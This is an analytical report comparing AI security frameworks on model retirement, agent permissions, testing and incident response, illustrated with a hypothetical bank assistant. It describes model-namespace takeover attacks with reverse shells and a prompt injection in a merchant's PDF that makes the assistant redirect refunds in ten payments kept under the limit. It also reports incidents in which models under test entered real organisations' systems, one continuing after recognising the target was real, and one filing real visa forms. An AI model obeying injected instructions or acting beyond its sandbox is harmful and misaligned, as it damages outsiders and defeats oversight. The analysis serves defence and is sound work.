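Each control links to the provisions it serves and to the evidence that the company has applied it. In one of Dhiman's worked examples, a bank keeps one set of bias tests, decision logs and impact assessments for its credit-scoring system. It uses the same records for the ISO auditor, the regulator and its own risk process under NIST's framework.

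Dhiman keeps the instruments' conclusions about risk separate. The Act makes credit scoring high-risk because it is on a list, while a bank using NIST's approach might judge its own system fairly safe. The taxonomy records both results so that a finding of low risk can't override a legal duty.

Dhiman's taxonomy has a security domain that includes Article 15, which is missing from the table by Batzolis and colleagues. But the taxonomy sorts provisions by topic and doesn't show when the work has to happen. The bank would learn that its bias tests satisfy three instruments, but not that it should examine the data for bias before training the model. The nine-category mapping is better for showing timing, once someone corrects its misplaced entries. A company could use the taxonomy to avoid duplicating evidence and the mapping to schedule the work.

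Neither scheme has had a field trial. Dhiman also acknowledges that a certificate doesn't establish legal compliance, even when the instruments are combined, and that all three only partly cover general-purpose models and agents. After filling in all eight domains, the bank would still have to work out where the refund tool's spending limit belongs.

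## Retirement, the stage most often left out

Each monthly update to the bank's assistant retired an older set of weights, so most versions were out of use before the bank switched the assistant off. After two years of updates, about two dozen versions may still be on servers, in backups or on engineers' laptops. Switching off the last one stops customers from sending messages but does not delete any of these copies.

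| What remains | What can go wrong | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone who copies the file extracts training data from it | Remove personal data before fine-tuning; encrypt every copy and later destroy the encryption key |
| Copies and fine-tuned descendants | They keep running without fixes or warnings | Record who receives the weights; publish a withdrawal notice |
| Document store | Files, and the embeddings computed from them, stay readable | Delete the embeddings and backups along with the files |
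| Logs | They expose customers' messages and sometimes passwords | Restrict access and set a deletion date |
| Access keys | They still open other systems, such as the one for refunds | Revoke them with the service that issued them |
| Public name | A stranger registers it and serves a malicious model | Keep the account, even if it is empty |

Old weights are in one respect easier to attack than a live service, because a thief can make unlimited attempts with no filter. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test for extracting training text. A researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data, and counts a success if it produces the other 50 word for word. The paper reports that extraction remains a risk even for production models, whose developers try to prevent it.

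Keys are easy to mishandle because deleting a key does not revoke it. If the bank erases the file that holds the refund system's key, anyone who copied the key earlier can still use it. The logs may also contain copies. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, studied apps on public model hubs and flagged 936 whose code seemed to write secrets such as keys to their logs. They checked 500 of the flagged cases by hand and confirmed 94.

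### A name that someone else can claim

The best-documented retirement attack exploits abandoned account names and requires no access to the old system. Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by the author's name and the model's name. After an author deletes an account, anyone can register the author's name again. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that an attacker can do this, recreate the model's name, and supply a malicious file to every program that still requests the original.

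If the author deletes the account, those programs fail until the attacker registers the name, so someone may notice. The takeover is harder to spot if the models were first transferred to another account. Suppose a start-up sells its models to a larger company, which moves them to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so customers' programs keep working. If the start-up then deletes its empty account, an attacker can register the name, which breaks the redirection. The programs then fetch the attacker's model without ever having shown an error message.

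Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two cloud services. They looked for models that each service still offered although the author's account no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, which is code that connects back to an attacker and accepts commands. Both services ran it. The researchers removed the malicious code after each demonstration.

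| Where | What the researchers found | Fix reported |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | They gained control of the container running the model, which had limited access to other systems | Daily scans block deployment of models whose author has gone |
| Microsoft Azure AI Foundry | They gained the permissions of the endpoint running the model, a first foothold in a customer's cloud | None |
| Kaggle, Google's data-science hub | It offered several models with claimable names | None |
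| Open-source projects on GitHub | Thousands referred to claimable names | None; maintainers have to correct their own code |

SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* also mentions only Google's fix, although the researchers notified Microsoft and Hugging Face too. Google's scans are an improvement, but if they check only whether an author exists, they would miss a name that an attacker had already re-registered.

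Users of a model can protect themselves without waiting for the hub. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, which means requesting one exact version by its identifier. An attacker who recreates the name can't recreate that version, so the download should fail instead of delivering the attacker's model. They also recommend scanning the model and then keeping a private copy, and searching code, including default settings and comments, for old names. The private copy is the better choice for the bank, because pinning doesn't help once the author has deleted the pinned version.

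An even simpler defence is for the publisher to keep the account. The Hugging Face hub neither removes inactive accounts nor gives their names to others, according to a reply in *Claiming inactive username*, an undated thread on the company's forum. This defence may not work on GitHub, which forbids holding account names inactively for future use and may remove or rename such accounts.

Gu and colleagues found a variant that affects apps. Hugging Face gives each app a web address by joining the user's name and the app's name with a hyphen, but user names can contain hyphens too. An app called "chat-demo" by the user "bank" therefore gets the same address as an app called "demo" by the user "bank-chat". Once the bank deletes its app, the other user can take over the address without controlling the bank's account. Any website that embedded the bank's app would display the attacker's page.

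Over 30 days in 2025, Gu and colleagues counted 5,069 deleted apps on Hugging Face. They found 152 websites that embedded apps from the hub, and nine of those websites were open to this takeover. Nine may be an undercount, because their search tool didn't cover every site. Pinning a model's version would not have protected these websites, because they embed a live page by its address.

In another attack from the same study, deletion does not cancel access. An attacker guesses the name that an organisation will use on the hub, registers it, creates a private app, obtains an access token and deletes everything. The token stays valid for 24 hours. If the organisation registers the name and creates the expected app within that time, the attacker can use the token to get into it. By repeating the cycle, the attacker can wait indefinitely. Guessing is feasible because about half of the organisations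 with apps on Hugging Face used the same name as an organisation on GitHub. Hugging Face has fixed several of the problems that Gu and colleagues reported, but it had not yet fixed platform flaws such as publicly readable logs when the researchers wrote to the apps' owners.

### What the frameworks ask for

ETSI's EN 304 223 has two provisions on end of life, and neither mentions keys, logs or public names.

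Provision 5.5.1-1 requires developers and operators who transfer or share ownership of training data or a model to involve the data custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". Read literally, a company would have to destroy what it is handing over. ETSI presumably means the copy the seller keeps, but that reading doesn't work for shared ownership, where both parties need a copy. The provision also doesn't mention the old name, although a takeover of that name is hardest to notice after a transfer.

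Under provision 5.5.1-2, a developer or operator that decommissions a model or system must involve the data custodians and "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". That list omits the model's weights. The principle's title refers to "data and model disposal", so an auditor would probably expect the bank to dispose of them too, but the bank could argue otherwise. Keys might count as configuration details, but the provision would only require the bank to delete them, and the bank needs to revoke them.

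A more useful provision for retirement is in ETSI's development phase, which requires developers, operators and data custodians to keep a full inventory of their assets and how they connect. A bank with an up-to-date inventory would know where its two dozen old versions are and which systems the refund key gives access to.

In the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, Govern 1.7 calls for procedures to decommission and phase out AI systems safely, without increasing risk. Manage 2.4 calls for ways to replace or deactivate a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, with clear responsibility for doing so. Manage 4.1 includes decommissioning in the plans for monitoring after deployment. These provisions make someone responsible for retirement more clearly than ETSI's wording does, but the framework doesn't list what that person should delete, revoke or keep.

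ISO/IEC 42001 has no AI-specific control on how to retire a system. Its annex mentions decommissioning in control A.4.6, which requires an organisation to document the people and skills it uses for that and other work. An auditor could therefore ask who at the bank is competent to retire the assistant.

Batzolis and colleagues write that ENISA's framework covers the lifecycle from concept to decommissioning, but that its security guidance is high-level and not broken down by stage. The decommissioning stage in their own lifecycle model leaves out document stores, logs and models derived from the retired one.

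RAND lists decommissioning only under design and operation. Including design makes sense because an engineer who plans for retirement can give the assistant its own keys and storage, which are easier to remove later. But because RAND leaves out development, developers get no reminder to delete abandoned checkpoints, which can contain the same training data as the finished model.

### Weights that are already public

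None of these provisions works well for a published model. ETSI concedes that some of its provisions for developers are "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models. A developer can delete its own files and take down the page, but people who downloaded the weights still have them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that repackaged copies of such models stay available after the original disappears.

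*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by risk. If a developer moves an open-weight model into the red zone after releasing it, nobody can reverse the release, so the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem. Possible measures include monitoring publicly hosted models derived from it and sharing warnings about incidents. These measures depend on hubs and users who have no duty to cooperate, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

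A withdrawn model's descendants can be hard to find. A developer can build a watermark into a model so that its output identifies the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that current watermarks can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging, pruning or quantisation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes how safety information becomes detached from a model's descendants, so a withdrawal notice on the original page may never reach the people running those descendants.

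The most dependable measures therefore come before the weights are released. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, whose developer gave access first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group, and made the weights available for public download only after safety evaluations. Until the weights are public, a developer can still withdraw the model.

Users of a rented model have the opposite problem, since they can't keep it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) notes that every request to such a model fails on the shutdown date. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice when it retired its Claude 3 models, and OpenAI scheduled six models for shutdown on one day in October 2026. The retirement schedules collected in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) give a shutdown date and a recommended replacement, though Google's omits the date of the notice.

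Replacing a withdrawn model in a hurry is a security risk, because a customer's filters and system prompt may not work the same way on a different model. Yet EN 304 223 doesn't expressly require developers to warn anyone before withdrawing a model. The nearest provision requires contingency plans for security risks when updates are unavailable. A customer's right to notice depends mostly on its contract, and someone who downloaded a free model usually has no contract that grants that right.

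### Delete or keep

The frameworks mostly treat retirement as deletion, but some records must be kept. Under Article 18 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service. A bank that built a loan-scoring model and retired it after two years would have to keep the documentation for eight more. Article 18 doesn't cover the model's weights, so the bank could delete the model and still comply.

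Researchers may need the retired models themselves to repeat published work. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers and found that in 41.6% of them, the model had a retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found almost three times as many papers citing deprecated models in mid-2026 as in late 2025.

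In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It now has to guard a growing archive that earns little or no money. The danger of a thief gaining a powerful model should fade as public models catch up, but the danger to privacy lasts longer because exposing a customer's medical history or debts can still harm them in 20 years.

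By contrast, EU data-protection law forbids organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. The bank could try to remove only the customers' data from its fine-tuned weights, a technique called unlearning, but Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to obscure knowledge rather than remove it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods. Their evidence concerns hazardous knowledge, but it is a good reason not to rely on unlearning for bank records either. The bank should keep the documents and delete the fine-tuned weights. In case it needs the original open-weight model again, it can keep a private copy or download the model later.

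Proving the deletion is harder. An auditor can confirm that the bank erased a particular disk, but no inspection can show that nobody kept a copy elsewhere. If the bank has always stored the weights encrypted, it can destroy the key to make every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups, but a copy that an engineer decrypted and saved would still be usable. None of the provisions on retirement sets a standard for proving deletion.

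### Do ordinary disposal rules suffice?

ISO/IEC 27001 already has controls for deleting information, disposing of equipment and removing access rights, and a certified bank follows them whenever it retires a payroll system. A security manager could reasonably object that retiring an assistant therefore doesn't need an AI framework. Applied carefully, these controls would deal with the logs, the files in the document store and the keys, which are about half of what the assistant leaves behind.

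The other half is easy to miss because some of it doesn't look like customer data and some of it is outside the bank. A clerk who deletes customer records may not realise that the fine-tuned weights and the embeddings also contain them. Copies of the model and models derived from it belong to other people, so the bank can't dispose of them, and rules about the bank's own assets don't require it to warn their users.

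Closing unused accounts is normally good practice, but it can do harm when the account holds a model's public name, because Hugging Face then releases the name to whoever asks for it next. Companies face the same problem with web domains, and many keep renewing domains long after they stop using them. The bank could add model names to the list of names it keeps.

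## AI agents and test environments

A list of an assistant's connections is useful only while it is accurate. It usually stays accurate for a model that only answers questions, because the developer has fixed the weights, the bank has written the system prompt, and outsiders can reach the model only through the chat window and the document store. But an agent's tools, permissions and memory can change while it runs, so a review at launch may not describe the system customers use a week later.

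Aikido, a security company, notes that agents can combine tools, plugins and other agents at run time and reuse saved memory across sessions. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to models. If a bank lets its assistant look for tools, the assistant might start using a currency converter on someone else's server. Whoever runs that server can then send text to the model, although nobody at the bank has assessed the server. Saved memory creates a similar risk, because an instruction saved from a merchant's PDF in March could affect a customer in June, after staff have deleted the file.

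Batzolis and colleagues divide the lifecycle by a rule under which an agent could enter a new stage mid-conversation.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Developers had designed half of the downloaded agents for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

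### Ten small refunds

Suppose the bank lets its assistant pay refunds of up to $200 without human approval. At launch, a refund can go only to the card used for the purchase. Six months later, another team adds a tool for changing where refunds go, because some customers have closed their cards. The assistant can also open disputes, one for each item on a receipt.

A merchant then hides a longer instruction in a PDF. When an honest customer asks about returning a $1,900 order, the assistant fetches the file and follows the instruction.

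| What the assistant does | What the bank's software checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the payout account to the merchant's | May the assistant edit payout accounts? | Allowed |
| Opens ten disputes of $190 | May the assistant open disputes? | Allowed |
| Pays ten refunds of $190 | Is each refund within $200? | Allowed |

The bank's policy forbids sending $1,900 to a new account without approval, but its software allowed all 21 actions. Each permission has a legitimate use, so removing one would inconvenience honest customers. The bank needs a check that takes earlier actions into account. With a cap of $200 per customer per day, the merchant would have received $190, or nothing if the bank also held refunds to any account changed in the past week.

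One team assessed the $200 limit when money could go only to the original card, and the other assessed a tool that moves no money by itself. Neither team was careless, but nobody assessed the limit and the tool together. With n tools there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 pairs for 20 tools, before counting longer chains. Limiting the outcomes that matter, such as money or customer data leaving the bank, is more practical than reviewing every combination.

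### A stage, a rule or a list of risks

Batzolis and colleagues added a stage for this problem, "Agency and permission control", which covers MCP and the protocols for communication between agents. The threats in this stage include chains of permitted actions, as in the bank example, and agents that gain extra rights by exploiting another agent's trust.

Batzolis and colleagues claim that no other framework they reviewed has such a stage. None has a heading for one, but the design phase of ETSI's standard already includes a mandatory rule limiting a system's permissions (provision 5.1.2-6). Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that SAIF 2.0's additions for agents "corroborate the need" for their stage, but object that SAIF is organised by risk, not by lifecycle.

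OWASP also organises agent security by risk, in a separate list. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduce its ten entries in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident named |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01: Goal hijack | Hidden prompts make an assistant leak data | EchoLeak |
| ASI02: Tool misuse | An agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03: Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent act far beyond its intended scope | None |
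| ASI04: Supply chain | Someone poisons a component that the agent uses at run time | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05: Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads an agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06: Memory and context poisoning | Planted memories change later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07: Communication between agents | Forged messages misdirect a group of agents | None |
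| ASI08: Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | None |
| ASI09: Human trust | A confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action | None |
| ASI10: Rogue agents | An agent conceals its actions or acts on its own | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say these are "not theoretical risks", though they name an incident for only six of the ten. The entry on human trust matters to the bank because the bank falls back on human approval for large refunds. The approval screen should show the payout account and the day's total, since the assistant's explanation may be misleading.

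The frameworks overlap partly because the same people worked on them. Sotiropoulos wrote the guide that became the companion to ETSI's standard, and NIST's Apostol Vassilev was on the review board for the OWASP list.

For permissions granted in advance, the claimed gap is mostly a matter of where the guidance appears. Its location still matters because the team that added the payout tool was working on a live service and might never have opened a chapter on design, even though ETSI's design rules also require reviewing the risks again when a setting changes.

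ETSI does not address combinations of permissions. Its rule covers the permissions a system needs, and the bank's assistant needed all three. The rule also depends on someone granting each permission, which doesn't happen when an agent starts using a new tool by itself. No ETSI provision mentions saved memory, although the requirement to check data and inputs might extend to it.

A separate stage doesn't fill these gaps. Batzolis and colleagues name the danger of chained actions but give no control for it. OWASP's principle of "least agency" comes closer to providing one. Aikido summarises it as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. For the bank, that could mean limiting both the size of each payment and the number of payments the assistant makes before a person checks them.

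Agents also lack an agreed form of identity. Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarised comments that companies and other groups sent to NIST on securing agents. Many commenters, including Okta and Cloudflare, want each agent to have its own verifiable identity, with narrow permissions that a company can revoke at machine speed. Speed matters because the bank's assistant could complete its 21 actions before anyone read an alert. Commenters agreed that NIST's existing identity standard, SP 800-63, is the right foundation but incomplete for agents. They also rejected relying on a model's refusals as a security control.

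This gap is more serious than the missing stage. NIST's November draft adds an index of attacks on agents, but the bank can't use it to identify which agent made a payment or to cut off that agent alone.

### When the test does the damage

Most frameworks treat testing as a way to find problems before they hurt anyone. ETSI, for example, requires companies to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Batzolis and colleagues give red teaming its own stage, but the dangers they list there, such as harmful models built to pass the tests, don't include harm from the test itself. An agent under test can do much more harm to outsiders than a fraud model, which only produces scores.

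On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and accessed Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which models got into the real systems of three organisations.

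Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but it still produced real intrusions because Anthropic runs so many tests. The earliest incident was in April. When Anthropic tried to contact the organisations in late July, neither of the two it reached had noticed anything.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs such tests, had left the connection open. One model kept going after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is reasonable for most of what happened, but less so for the model that kept going. Anthropic also cautions that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison between models.

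A wider review supports the operational explanation. Anthropic checked 481 million transcripts and found four cases, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another disclosure, from October, that did not involve a hacking exercise. An Anthropic model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

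Testing can be riskier than deployment because models may run without the safeguards added for release. Anthropic left these safeguards out of the cybersecurity tests to measure what the models could do, and says they would have blocked the behaviour. Without them, the test environment has to contain the models. Anthropic now says such environments increasingly need to meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

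ETSI's standard only partly meets that need. It requires separate environments for development and tuning, backed by technical controls, but doesn't mention evaluation. The stated purpose is to keep non-public training data inside those environments, so an auditor could check where the data is stored without checking whether a model under test can reach the internet. The due diligence ETSI requires on outside providers would at least cover a testing partner.

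The standard is also not designed for academics who build systems only for research. Matias and Zhang report that University of Toronto researchers showed in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. An experiment like that needs strong containment even if nobody deploys the result. Lawyers also disagree over whether the EU's AI Act covers the testing companies do before release.

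The 32-stage model also has a gap here, since none of its four classes of threat actor covers an AI model that causes harm without an attacker. Its order is a problem too. Red teaming is in the model layer and permission control comes near the end of the application layer, so a developer who followed the stages in order would test an agent with tools before deciding which tools it may use. Permission control should start with the first test, so it works better as a layer across stages than as a late stage.

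NIST's SP 800-218A is a partial exception to the general neglect, since the monitoring it recommends starts during development.

### Who responds to an incident

After the visa disclosure, the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. NIST, NSA and CISA's October guidance on training and evaluation sets out voluntary practices for incidents that an AI system causes, as distinct from attacks on one.

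NIST had already begun work on the wider problem when OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed Hugging Face's systems. Two months earlier, on May 14, more than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on incident management. It included a panel on responsibilities "in the era of AI Agents", with a speaker from Hugging Face.

NIST published the workshop's findings in November as IR 8621. According to NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers participants' views on roles and on gaps in preparedness and response. Areas for future work include collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. A testing partner such as Irregular isn't clearly any of these, although the July incidents began with a misunderstanding between a developer and its testing partner. Anthropic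 says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that doesn't settle how other companies should divide responsibility with their testing partners.

The Future Society (2026), reporting on a 2025 roundtable in Athens, likewise concludes that accountability is "fragmented across the value chain". It adds that incidents come to light too late and that the capacity to respond "exists on paper only".

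The bank could use the AI Incident Response Framework from CoSAI (2025) for systems already in use. It follows NIST's sequence: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. For the preparation stage, CoSAI tells companies to log prompts, tool use and changes to memory. In the refund case, those logs would show the new payout account followed by ten payments, which a record of the conversation alone might not show.

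Containment is harder for an agent than for a chatbot. If a hidden instruction makes a bank's assistant issue refunds, switching off the refund tool would stop the payments, but the instruction might remain in the document store and the assistant's memory. CoSAI's guidance covers restoring an earlier model, clearing poisoned memory and rebuilding the document database, depending on how the company built the system. Restoring an earlier model would not help in this case, because nobody tampered with the weights.

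CoSAI also supplies playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures for handling particular attacks. The five playbooks cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, memory injection, poisoned document stores and the abuse of cloud credentials. None covers a mistake that a system makes without an attacker. If the bank's assistant misread a failed web page and submitted a real form instead of a practice one, the bank's staff could still use the logs, but they would have to write the procedure themselves.

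## The frameworks side by side, and whether using several closes the gaps

A company could fill the gaps in one framework by adopting several, but only if they leave out different things. The table compares nine of the main frameworks on 13 activities in a system's life, and then on operations and governance.

- ● Own stage: the framework gives the activity a stage, phase, component or lifecycle label to itself.
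- ◐ Merged: the framework has requirements or advice for the activity, but groups them with other activities.
- ○ Mentioned: the framework names the activity without explaining how to secure it, or reaches it only through a general rule, such as one on all training data.
- – Absent: neither of these. A blanket duty to be secure doesn't count, and nor does naming an activity only to exclude it.

For operations and governance, ● means that the framework treats them as a layer across all stages, and ◐ means that it ties them to particular stages or topics.

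| Framework | Data sourcing | Labelling | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Evaluation | Packaging and signing | Distribution | Deployment | Agent permissions | Monitoring | Updates | Retirement | Operations | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | ◐ | ○ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ● | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ● | ◐ | ◐ |
| NIST attack taxonomy | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ○ | – | ◐ | ○ |
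| MITRE ATLAS | ◐ | ○ | ◐ | ◐ | ○ | ● | ◐ | ◐ | ● | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | – | ◐ | ○ |
| Google SAIF, with CoSAI's tags | ● | ○ | ◐ | ◐ | ○ | ● | ◐ | ◐ | ● | ● | ◐ | ◐ | ○ | ◐ | ● |
| NIST SP 800-218A | ◐ | ○ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | – | – | ◐ | ◐ | ○ | ◐ | ◐ |
| 32-stage model | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| NIST AI RMF | ◐ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ◐ | – | ◐ | ◐ | ○ | ◐ | ○ | ◐ | ◐ | ● |
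| ISO/IEC 42001 | ◐ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | – | ◐ | ● | ○ | ◐ | ◐ | ○ | ◐ | ● |
| EU AI Act | ◐ | ◐ | ◐ | ○ | ○ | ◐ | – | ◐ | ◐ | ○ | ◐ | ◐ | ○ | ◐ | ● |

Some of these marks could reasonably be one step higher or lower. ETSI has one principle on testing and another on monitoring, so an analyst who treated its 13 principles as stages would give it ● for both. The two ● marks for ATLAS are based on the lifecycle labels on its mitigations, because its tactics don't follow the lifecycle.

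The eight frameworks other than the 32-stage model have 104 marks for the 13 activities. Of these, 62 are "merged" and only seven are "absent". The frameworks rarely omit an activity completely. More often, they include some advice on it under a heading where the person doing that job may not look.

Labelling and retirement get the least coverage, since only two of the eight frameworks give either of them more than a mention. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) finds that frameworks are more specific about deployment than about pre-training or data governance. The table partly supports this, as four of the eight frameworks have a separate stage for deployment and none has one for any kind of training.

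A framework can have a separate stage for an activity without giving useful advice about it. ETSI's deployment phase has no technical controls. SP 800-218A has no lifecycle stages, but it recommends storing reward models apart from other models. The 32-stage model has a full row partly because the columns are close to the activities it was designed to separate. That row would be empty if the columns were for requirements that a company could check itself against.

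### Comparisons by organisations with their own frameworks

The published comparisons have the same problem. Batzolis and colleagues rate five earlier frameworks, from bodies such as NIST and Google, and seven earlier research papers. None of the 12 gets the top rating for security-specific stages or for links to governance, and only ENISA's and ETSI's frameworks get it for covering a system from end to end. The 32-stage model gets the top rating on all three criteria.

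That result was certain from the start because the criteria match the four gaps that Batzolis and colleagues set out to close. They also rate their own evidence as "mixed", although they describe the model as "analytically derived rather than empirically measured". Their list omits SP 800-218A, which treats preference data separately from fine-tuning data and so doesn't fit their account of earlier work. It also omits the NIST AI RMF, which calls for retirement procedures, although they use that framework elsewhere in the paper.

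The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* similarly rates frameworks on seven dimensions: content safety, AI security, lifecycle scope, agents and tools, multiple kinds of media, supply chain, and "unified integration".

| Framework | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| NIST attack taxonomy | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| OWASP's top tens | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Guidelines from AI companies | 0 | 6 | 1 |
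| Cisco's own framework | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Cisco's "no" for ATLAS on content safety isn't much of a criticism, because MITRE never meant ATLAS to cover harmful content such as hate speech. Cisco also objects that ATLAS doesn't prescribe controls, but acknowledges that the first release of its own framework doesn't comprehensively match controls to attackers' objectives.

The two comparisons disagree about the NIST taxonomy. Cisco gives it a "yes" for lifecycle scope, while Batzolis and colleagues fail it on end-to-end coverage because it has no decommissioning stage. Both ratings are defensible, since the taxonomy covers attacks from data collection to the running system but no later stage. Cisco describes its own lifecycle as running from data collection to incident response and remediation, which also leaves out decommissioning, so it would probably fail Batzolis and colleagues' test too.

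CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (July 2025) examines whether security teams can act on the frameworks' guidance. It concludes that NIST's frameworks "excel at risk identification but fall short on implementation specifics", and that NIST's risk management framework assumes traditional software releases, not continuous model updates. It considers OWASP's top ten for language models more practical, because a team can start work on prompt injection straight away, but too narrow.

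CoSAI also says that ATLAS describes attacks well but lacks countermeasures. This is too strong, since ATLAS listed 26 mitigations two months later, but it is partly right. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes an assessment tool built on ATLAS's mitigations, which were so general that people had to link each one to specific controls. A security team that wants to use the mitigations has to do the same work.

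*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. OWASP's agentic security project scored highest, with 65.3% coverage, and five threats got no coverage from any framework.

The 65.3% probably overstates the share of threats that OWASP covers. Nguyen and colleagues used a three-point scale, and their averages suggest that it runs from 1 to 3. If so, 65.3% is an average score of 1.96 out of 3, and a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%. Measured from the bottom of the scale, OWASP's coverage would be about 48%, which fits better with their statement that no framework covers the majority of any category.

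The threat list also has limits, because a generative AI system proposed about 1,700 candidate threats and a single certified professional did the first review. The study still gives some support for combining frameworks, because OWASP's project scores highest for design and a toolkit from the US defence department's Chief Digital and AI Office scores highest for development and operation.

### The compliance-security gap

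*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tries to measure how much security a company gets from complying with a governance framework. Five researchers read three documents line by line: the NIST AI RMF, the UK data-protection regulator's AI risk toolkit, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They recorded a "concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security. Four industry experts then reviewed some of the concerns, mainly the most serious.

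The researchers rated each concern for probability and severity, and found 136 in total. Their main measure is the Compliance-Security Gap Percentage:

CSGP = (concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns) × 100.

The paper reports gaps of 69% to 80%, but these don't match its own counts.

| Document | Concerns | High or extremely high | Gap from these counts | Gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
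| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.2% |
| EU checklist (ALTAI) | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.0% |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.0% |

The counts come from the paper's section on each document. Its summary of risk levels swaps the NIST and ALTAI figures, and its discussion gives NIST's gap as 56.4%. If the counts are right, the three documents are nearly equal and the ranking does not hold.

The measure would be misleading even if the arithmetic were correct. The 69.23% reported for NIST's framework is the share of the auditors' own concerns that they rated as serious, but the paper describes it as the share of identified risks that the framework leaves "unaddressed". A document with one serious flaw and no others would have a gap of 100%, and adding ten trivial flaws would reduce the gap to 9%.

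The researchers also assumed that companies would follow each document perfectly and use nothing else, and they didn't estimate how many problems they had missed. They acknowledge that none of the three documents is mainly a security standard, but defend choosing them on the grounds that many organisations use them as security guides.

The individual concerns are more useful than the percentages. Of the 78 concerns about NIST's framework, 32 involve processes the text doesn't define well enough, such as decommissioning third-party components. The UK toolkit suggests mapping how data flows through a system but doesn't require it. These examples support CoSAI's view that the documents set goals for companies but often leave out how to meet them.

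### Three documents at the bank

Suppose the bank uses ETSI's EN 304 223, ATLAS and ISO/IEC 42001 together. This is a sensible selection because the three are organised differently. IAPS's *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks* recommends combining frameworks organised by function, by lifecycle and by threat, since each can reveal gaps the others miss. EN 304 223 follows the lifecycle, ATLAS follows threats, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, which is close to IAPS's functional type.

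The table takes nine problems that the bank could face with its assistant.

| Problem | EN 304 223 | ATLAS | ISO/IEC 42001 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered weights on the public hub | Developers must publish hashes | Verify files | Manage suppliers | Caught, with overlap |
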